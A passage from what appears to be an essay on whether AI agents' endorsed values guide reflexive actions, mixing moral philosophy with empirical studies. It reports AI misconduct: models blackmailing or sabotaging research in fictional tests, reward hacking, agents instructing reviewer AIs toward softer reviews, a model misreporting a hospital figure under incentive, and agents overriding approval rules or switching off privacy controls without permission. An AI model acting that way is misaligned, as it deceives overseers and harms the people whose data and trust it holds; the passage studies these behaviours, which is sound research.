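This gives some reason to doubt that deliberation will shrink as models improve, although it doesn't compare deliberation with reflex, since both agents reasoned in writing. A worker that can write a whole program module in one go leaves the controller with more finished pieces to judge and combine, and these choices benefited from extra thought when the budget was large enough. Christensen and colleagues describe something similar in meshed control, where practice frees people to think about the wider situation.

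### Decisions that may resist automation

Russell and Wefald themselves expected faster methods to replace some deliberation. In a summary of their book *Do the Right Thing*, Furcy (1999) notes that they consider compilation important, because it turns deliberation into a quicker way of reaching the same decisions. Several kinds of decision look hard to compile, for different reasons.

New situations are the most obvious case where agents will still need to deliberate, because they don't meet Kahneman and Klein's condition for skilled intuition that a person has had the chance to practise. More varied training could teach a model to respond reflexively to almost any particular situation, and it may handle others by generalising. But training for one-off cases is rarely worthwhile, and people will give better agents more unusual work, so agents will probably keep meeting new situations.

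It may be easier to train an agent to notice when it needs to think. Wang, Bai and colleagues describe an agent that goes on using a database's old column names after someone has changed them. Deliberation can't help an agent that doesn't realise anything has changed. *Learning Situation-Conditioned Thinking Policies for Long-Term LLM Agents* (Su, 2026) trains a small model to recognise situations and suggest what to think about, while a large model does the reasoning. For example, if a machine has carried a heavy load and later vibrates slightly, the small model could suggest considering a positioning error before one occurs. Such suggestions raised a DeepSeek model's score on a reasoning test from 0.79 to 0.87 out of 1. An agent can thus learn to recognise by reflex when to deliberate, even if it still has to deliberate explicitly.

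Irreversible commitments need deliberation because of their stakes, even when the reasoning is simple. In the earlier example of turn 195, if reasoning costs five cents and a mistake costs a million dollars, reasoning pays for itself by preventing one mistake in every 20 million such decisions. Training might bring an agent's error rate without deliberation that close to its error rate with it, but no developer could run enough trials to confirm this. Since a job contains few irreversible steps, it makes sense for the agent to keep deliberating before each one.

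That argument assumes thinking doesn't make the decision worse. Dahal and colleagues found that their controller did worse than the simpler agent on a set of chess problems, apparently because extra checking led it to abandon correct answers. But when an agent wrongly decides against a deletion, the result is usually only a delay. A developer can also reduce the need for deliberation by making the deletion reversible, for instance by having a program keep a copy of the old database for a year.

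When goals or instructions conflict, the agent has to notice the conflict and then resolve it. In the payments tables example, the agent seems to have failed to notice, and more training could plausibly make noticing reflexive. Resolving a conflict can also become reflexive if the same rule always applies. If an agent must never switch off privacy controls without permission, it doesn't need to weigh anything at turn 140. A reflex is harder to train when the answer depends on details such as how many customers the fault affects, how long the controls would be off and who could see the data in the meantime. Training can cover common combinations of these details, but the number of combinations grows quickly as more details matter.

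Delayed feedback also makes reflexes hard to train. If nobody finds out for a year whether the company needed the 4,000 deleted records, training can't reward the right choice soon enough to be of much use. Daw and colleagues' account suggests that planning works better here, because an agent can plan from a few known facts about billing and customers without having seen the final outcome many times. A developer could still train a model on the conclusions of its own reasoning, as Yu and colleagues did, and its reflexes might then match those conclusions, including any mistaken ones.

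Agents seem to need a second look to detect their own errors. Dahal and colleagues measured how well agents could tell correct work from incorrect work by pairing one example of each and counting how often the correct one received the better rating. With Gemini 3.1 Pro on mathematical proofs, the workers' confidence in their own answers was higher for the correct proof 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The controller rated the correct proof higher 88% of the time. The difference was smaller with the other models and almost disappeared for GPT-5.5 on one test.

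This second look doesn't always require deliberation. A program can count the records in both databases, and another model could learn to spot common mistakes in a single pass. More training should therefore automate detection of errors with a recognisable form. It will help less with errors in the plan itself. If the agent has misunderstood which customers count as inactive, every record may copy correctly and every routine check may pass. To find the mistake, the agent would have to compare what it has been doing with what the user asked for.

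When an agent must justify a choice to others, someone or something will always have to state the reasons, but the agent doesn't have to deliberate before choosing. It could delete the 4,000 records by reflex and write an explanation when the owner asks for one. Training could produce both the reflex and a fluent explanation, whether or not the explanation describes what led to the choice. If the owner has to approve the deletion beforehand, the agent must give its reasons before it acts, and the owner may raise an objection that it hasn't considered.

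## Whether endorsed values survive when an agent acts without deliberating

If the database agent deletes the 4,000 records by reflex, the objection's last premise implies that its endorsed values played no part in that choice, because they affect its actions only through explicit deliberation. But someone who grabs a child about to step into traffic doesn't deliberate either, and few people would conclude that concern for the child played no part. Whether the premise is true depends partly on what it takes to act on a value and partly on how models behave when they can't reason first.

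### Reflection as the source of an agent's values

Harry Frankfurt's 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* gives the best-known argument for tying values to reflection. It describes a drug addict who wants the drug but also wants to stay off it. The addict sides with the second desire, even if it is weaker, by wanting it to prevail. Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. A creature without any such volitions, which he calls a wanton, follows whichever desire is strongest and doesn't care which that is. On this account, a desire is the agent's own when the agent wants to act on it.

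Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a second-order volition is just one more desire. If it gets its authority from a third-order desire, that desire needs a fourth, and so on without end. Frankfurt later answered that the series stops when the agent is wholehearted, meaning roughly that it is satisfied with its commitment and not inclined to reconsider. This answer may work, but it implies that a settled disposition ends the series rather than further thinking.

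Frankfurt never required reflection at the moment of acting. His 1971 essay mentions people who are kind when they want to be kind, without any forethought or self-control. On this view, a reflexive action can express an agent's values as long as the agent wants to act on the desire behind it.

Christine Korsgaard gives reflection a larger role in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). A self-conscious agent can notice an impulse and ask whether to act on it. Once it asks, it needs a reason, and the strength of the impulse isn't one. It looks for a reason by checking whether it could endorse the action as the person it takes itself to be, such as a parent, a doctor or a citizen. An agent that sees a fault at turn 140 and switches off the privacy controls has skipped this check. It would have applied a value if it had asked whether a trustworthy keeper of people's data would do that.

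People often act without checking whether they endorse their actions, yet still seem to act on their values. A nurse who comforts a frightened patient hasn't usually asked whether nurses should. Korsgaard can reply that the nurse was able to step back and would have approved. That seems right, and it suggests that a reasonable way to test AI agents is to ask whether they do by reflex what they would endorse if they stopped to think. But a reflexive action can pass this test, so this version of the view no longer supports the objection's premise.

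### Acting for reasons without deliberating

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that intelligent action can't always depend on thinking first:

1. Suppose that every intelligent action needs a prior act of thinking about what to do.
2. Thinking is itself something that people do well or badly, so it can be intelligent or stupid.
3. Intelligent thinking would then need an earlier act of intelligent thinking, and so on without end.
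4. Nobody can complete an endless series. So if anyone ever acts intelligently, some intelligent actions have no prior thinking behind them.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson replied in 2001 that knowledge can guide an action without any separate act of consulting it. Someone who turns a doorknob uses the knowledge that doors open that way, but doesn't recite it beforehand. Their reply defends the idea, which Ryle had also attacked, that intelligent action rests on knowledge of facts. But it doesn't refute step 4, which is the part that matters here.

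Ryle's regress is easy to see in a language model. A model that deliberates still produces each token in a single pass, without first deliberating about which token to write next. If the agent at turn 140 writes that the customers haven't agreed to this, some pass introduced the customers without any written reasoning that called for it. So if a value could never influence a single pass, it couldn't influence the deliberation either.

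A defender of the premise could answer that many passes together can do what one can't, as they do in long calculations. Once a sentence about the customers is in the context, the agent is more likely to take them into account in later passes. This is probably true, and it may be much of what deliberation contributes. But a value still has one chance to come up when the agent acts reflexively, and deliberation gives it more.

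In *Deliberation and Acting for Reasons* (2012), Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder extend the regress argument from intelligence to reasons. People start deliberating for reasons, such as the difficulty of a decision, and they stop for reasons too. If acting for a reason always required deliberation, they would first have to deliberate about whether to deliberate, and so on. So people must be able to do some things for reasons without deliberating. If this is possible for mental acts, it is hard to deny that it is also possible for a quick reply in conversation. Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that deliberation helps people respond to reasons better, but that they can respond to reasons without it. It isn't clear what would justify exempting deliberation from a rule that covers every other action.

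Acting for a reason is still different from acting on a value that one endorses. Arpaly's *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) discusses Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery. When Huck thinks it over, he concludes that he ought to turn Jim in, as the adults around him have taught him, but he finds that he can't. Arpaly argues that Huck acts for a good reason, since he has come to respond to Jim as a person, although he would never state this as a principle. So values can operate without deliberation, but they may differ from the values that deliberation would produce. The values Huck acted on were better than the ones he reached by deliberating, but an agent's could be worse.

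Peter Railton's *Practical Competence and Fluent Agency* (2009) helps explain how undeliberated action can respond to reasons. Experience shapes a person's expectations and feelings, which then adjust what the person does without an explicit judgement. A good teacher softens a question when a student looks upset, and would have asked it differently if the student had looked bored. The teacher's action depends on the right feature of the situation because of what the teacher has learned. One can test a model for the same dependence by changing the relevant feature. If the database agent switches off the controls just as readily when the tables hold home addresses as when they hold invented test data, concern for privacy isn't guiding it.

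Endorsed values can fail to guide an agent that acts without deliberating if it learned to respond to the wrong things. A teacher trained in a school that cared only about quiet classrooms, for example, might be just as fluent as a better-trained teacher but respond to the wrong things in the classroom.

### Virtue, routine and bad habits

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus were optimistic about acting without deliberation. In *What Is Morality?* (1990), they applied their stages of skill to ethics, from following a rule such as "never lie" to responding to each situation without consulting rules. On their account, people learn from feeling satisfaction or regret afterwards, as chess players learn from winning or losing. They concluded that spontaneous response is more mature than reasoning from principles. But someone with bad values will feel satisfied at the wrong times, so this feedback can make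 the values worse. And when two supposed experts respond differently, they need some way to decide who is right. The Dreyfuses can say that the two should compare how they see the situation, but that comparison is itself an important use of deliberation.

In *Intelligent Virtue* (2011), Julia Annas also treats virtue as a skill, but she distinguishes skill from routine. Someone who drives to work the same way every day may take that route by mistake on a day off. A pianist's playing is just as immediate, yet the pianist understands the piece and keeps improving. On Annas's account, people acquire a virtue by learning why their teachers act as they do, as well as by copying them. They can then act immediately and still give their reasons when asked. Their endorsed values survive without deliberation because those values have become part of the skill.

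A critic can point to experts who can't explain their judgments, like the nurses who sensed infections before tests detected them. Annas can answer that ethics is different because people owe one another reasons for how they treat each other. The opposite problem seems more serious with language models, which may explain an action fluently without describing what led to it.

Either kind of learning could happen in an AI agent. If a developer trains a model on choices it made after careful deliberation, its reflexes may inherit the values behind those choices, much as Yu and colleagues' model inherited its verdicts on chatbot replies. But if the training score depends only on whether the migration finished, the agent could learn to drop awkward records by reflex because that is quicker than asking the owner, even if it would say on reflection that this was wrong.

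Training does seem to teach some habits of this kind. Anthropic says it is trying to fix or remove training environments that reward misaligned behaviour, and that reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) becomes harder to reduce as models advance. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AIs that launch other AIs to review their work and instruct them in ways that lead to softer reviews. The essay tentatively attributes this to a learned tendency to downplay problems.

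Training on something harmless can also change a model's habits as a side effect. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained eight models on school maths problems with written solutions. The models then gave harmful answers to harmful requests about 5 percentage points more often on average, though some models hardly changed. Training that only required copying text from similar problems had almost no effect.

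### Teaching a model reasons

The best evidence that training can also instil good values comes from Anthropic. In fictional tests, some Claude models had blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes several ways of training this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting a similar temptation reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

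A larger set of such examples reduced the rate to about 1%. So did a set of conversations one twenty-eighth the size, in which the user faced the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the rate rose to 19%.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a similar test on a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

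Annas would probably have predicted much of this, since the model learned less from examples of good behaviour than from examples that explained it. But the results don't show that the new values work without deliberation. The training conversations had the model's private reasoning switched off, but they contained explanations written for the user. And in a sample that Kutasov and colleagues quote, the trained model considers five options at length before deciding against blackmail. Training may have changed what the model concludes when it deliberates without much changing how it acts when it doesn't. Running the same tests with written reasoning prevented would help to show whether this is the case.

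It is also uncertain which values the model endorses. After training on the constitution, it answered somewhat differently when asked what it thought than when asked what Claude thought. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a name other than Claude.

Other attempts to teach values through documents have had mixed results. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models could adopt different values after identical alignment training, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand. But in OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, the effects of training on documents about misaligned AIs tended to disappear once the model learned to reason. Whether the documents described aligned or misaligned AIs made little difference on more realistic chat and agent tests.

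Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training often generalises poorly. Kutasov and colleagues also saw this when training directly on temptations like those in the tests improved test scores but not the results of broader audits. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If models come to act without deliberating more often, poor generalisation in those actions will matter more.

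### The same model with and without reasoning

If a model needs deliberation to act on its endorsed values, its choices should fit those values less well when it can't reason. But switching reasoning on or off changes few verdicts on moral dilemmas. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave five leading models 100 scenarios with reasoning on and off. The verdict changed in 1% of scenarios for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5-397B. The ethical theory that the models gave as their basis changed more often, in 9% to 19% of scenarios.

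Claude's result is weak evidence that its moral judgement doesn't depend on written reasoning, because it wrote only 33 tokens on average. Qwen3.5's result is better evidence, because it averaged 2,639 tokens and still reached the same verdict 91% of the time. However, the scenarios included standard trolley problems, and models have probably seen many discussions of those. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) similarly found that a model's choice in six classic dilemmas depended mostly on the dilemma, not on how sophisticated its moral argument was.

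Judging what is right is easier than doing it, and the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that this gap widens sharply when models work as autonomous agents. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Principled Under Pressure*, measured the gap in five fairly small models. In one of the 248 scenarios, Dana has to report a hospital's average emergency-room wait. The true average is 38 minutes, but a figure below 30 would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. The model first reasons as an observer about which option Dana should choose. In a separate conversation, it plays Dana and must answer immediately with a single letter. OLMo-3-7B consistently judged that Dana should report the true figure, but when playing Dana it reported 29 minutes in 20 of 32 attempts.

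This model acted against its own judgement in about one in five of the scenarios that put it under the most pressure. Across all the scenarios, the incentives widened the gap between acting and judging by only about 2 percentage points in OLMo-3 and 3 in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and had no measurable effect on the other three models. One of those three, Tulu 3, started from the same weights as Meta's model and differed only in its later training. So acting immediately doesn't by itself let an incentive override a model's judgement.

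The models also had to give the judgements behind these percentages as a single letter. Llama-3.1 could therefore tell which option was right without written reasoning, but it was still more likely to choose the wrong one when it was the one acting, so its judgement didn't fully control its action. One stage of training, in which models learn from comparisons between better and worse answers, also made OLMo-3 and Tulu 3 slightly more inclined, by 1 to 2 percentage points, to take the advantageous option when nothing was at stake. These shifts are in the direction one would expect if training instils bad habits.

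Reblitz-Richardson then had the two models with a gap between judgement and action think about what was at stake before acting. For comparison, the models used the same number of tokens to restate the situation. Thinking about the stakes lowered the probability of the wrong option by 8 percentage points in OLMo-3, whose reasoning usually reached the length limit, and by 35 in Llama-3.1. For these models, deliberation brought actions closer to judgements, as the objection's premise implies.

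The effect of reasoning looks less reassuring when following a rule would hurt someone. In another 264 scenarios, the agent could obey a written approval rule and let a third party suffer a loss, openly break the rule to prevent the loss, or contact an approver who wouldn't respond in time. GPT-OSS-20B broke the rule to protect the third party in 54% of scenarios without reasoning and 25% with it. Its choice switched directly between obeying and breaking the rule in 44 scenarios, and in 42 of those it obeyed when it reasoned.

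Like Huck, the model had a protective first response that disappeared when it thought about the rules, but the model acted on its conclusion and Huck did not. In 25 of 31 clear cases, the model's reasoned judgement agreed with what it did after reasoning, so deliberation brought its conduct closer to what it endorsed. Whether that made the conduct better is debatable. Reblitz-Richardson broke the rule in nine of ten sample scenarios, but many developers would prefer agents that respect approval rules even when this has drawbacks.

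Reasoning also seems to make models more honest. Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026), in *Think Before You Lie*, asked models what to do in situations where being honest meant giving something up, such as correcting a manager who praises the wrong person when a raise depends on it. When the models had to answer immediately, they favoured honesty about 80% of the time. They favoured it more often when they reasoned first, and longer reasoning generally increased the effect, though not in Gemini 3 Flash. People, by contrast, tend to become more honest under time pressure.

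The arguments in the reasoning can't fully explain this. Yuan and colleagues gave another model the reasoning without its conclusion and had it predict the recommendation. Its predictions were correct about 97% of the time when the recommendation was honest, but only 53% when it was deceptive. Deceptive recommendations were also less stable and often became honest when the researchers reworded the question or added noise to the network's activity. So reasoning may help partly by giving the model more chances to abandon an unstable answer.

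If that is right, honesty is already the default, and deliberation mainly makes lapses less likely. *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models* (2026) is consistent with this, since models told to answer untruthfully wrote more reasoning, possibly because they had to work against a truthful default. But Yuan and colleagues measured only what models recommend, and the hospital scenario shows that a model may act differently.

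Two other studies found that reasoning made things worse. In *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026) had models rate how far ten values, such as security and benevolence, should guide their advice in a given situation, then checked whether the advice reflected those ratings. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random labels score about 0.3, GPT-4o's score fell from 0.45 to 0.42 when it reasoned in four steps before giving advice. The scores of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B also fell by about 0.04, while Gemini 3 Flash's rose by 0.02. These changes are small, and the measure is crude. It counts a value that the advice doesn't mention as neutral, so a carefully reasoned answer that concentrates on two important values could score worse than one that mentions all ten.

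The results on harmful requests are harder to dismiss. Yan and colleagues compared four Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off:

| Model | Harmful answers, reasoning off | Harmful answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 14.1% |

With reasoning on, the models often focused on doing what the user wanted, such as writing a detailed tutorial, and overlooked the harm. Some of the increase may arise because reasoning makes harmful answers more thorough, which could raise their harm scores. But these models evidently refused many requests without deliberating, and deliberation made them less likely to refuse.

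The results may differ because the models reasoned about different things. Reblitz-Richardson told models to think about the stakes, and they followed the rules more closely. The models in Yan and colleagues' study were left to think about the request, and became more willing to fulfil it. At turn 140, an agent that reasons only about how to clear the fault might be more likely to switch off the privacy controls than one that acts immediately.

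### What a plan can carry

Earlier deliberation might also let an agent's values govern its reflexive steps. Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people have limited time to think, so they settle some questions in advance and then treat them as closed. If the database agent deliberates at turn 3 and decides, out of concern for the customers, never to switch off the privacy controls without permission, that concern still explains what it does by reflex at turn 140.

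People can also act on an earlier decision with little further thought. Peter Gollwitzer studied plans of the form "if a colleague offers me a cigarette, I will say no". After someone makes such a plan, the situation can prompt the response. A 2006 review of 94 tests by Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran found that these plans made people considerably more likely to reach their goals.

Models also respond to short written reminders. When Reblitz-Richardson put one sentence naming the relevant norm before the neutral restatement, OLMo-3's probability of choosing the wrong option fell by 2.5 percentage points, about a third of the effect of reasoning. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), a short instruction to behave well reduced ethical violations in text-based games, whether or not the agents reasoned first. These experiments used short tasks or games, but they suggest that a line in a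 plan can influence a choice the agent makes without fresh reasoning.

A plan can also protect a value even if nothing reminds the agent of it later. For instance, if the plan keeps the old database for a year, turn 195 no longer involves a deletion.

But a plan can cover only what the agent foresaw. Nobody knew at turn 3 that 4,000 records would fit no field, and an instruction to finish by Friday would give the agent a reason to drop them. An agent can also overlook a rule that is still in its context, as happened with the agent that proposed changing the payments tables. Or it can follow a rule too rigidly, obeying an approval requirement while someone else suffers for it. Bratman would say that a sensible planner reconsiders when circumstances change enough. However, the agent has to notice the change without deliberating, so its reflexes have to include enough concern for the customers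 to make it stop at turn 60.

The plan also reflects only the values the agent considered when making it. If the agent spent turn 3 working out the order of the tables and the fastest way to copy them, it deliberated without considering the customers. It could then follow that plan faithfully for 190 turns, and its endorsed values would have no more influence than if it had never deliberated.
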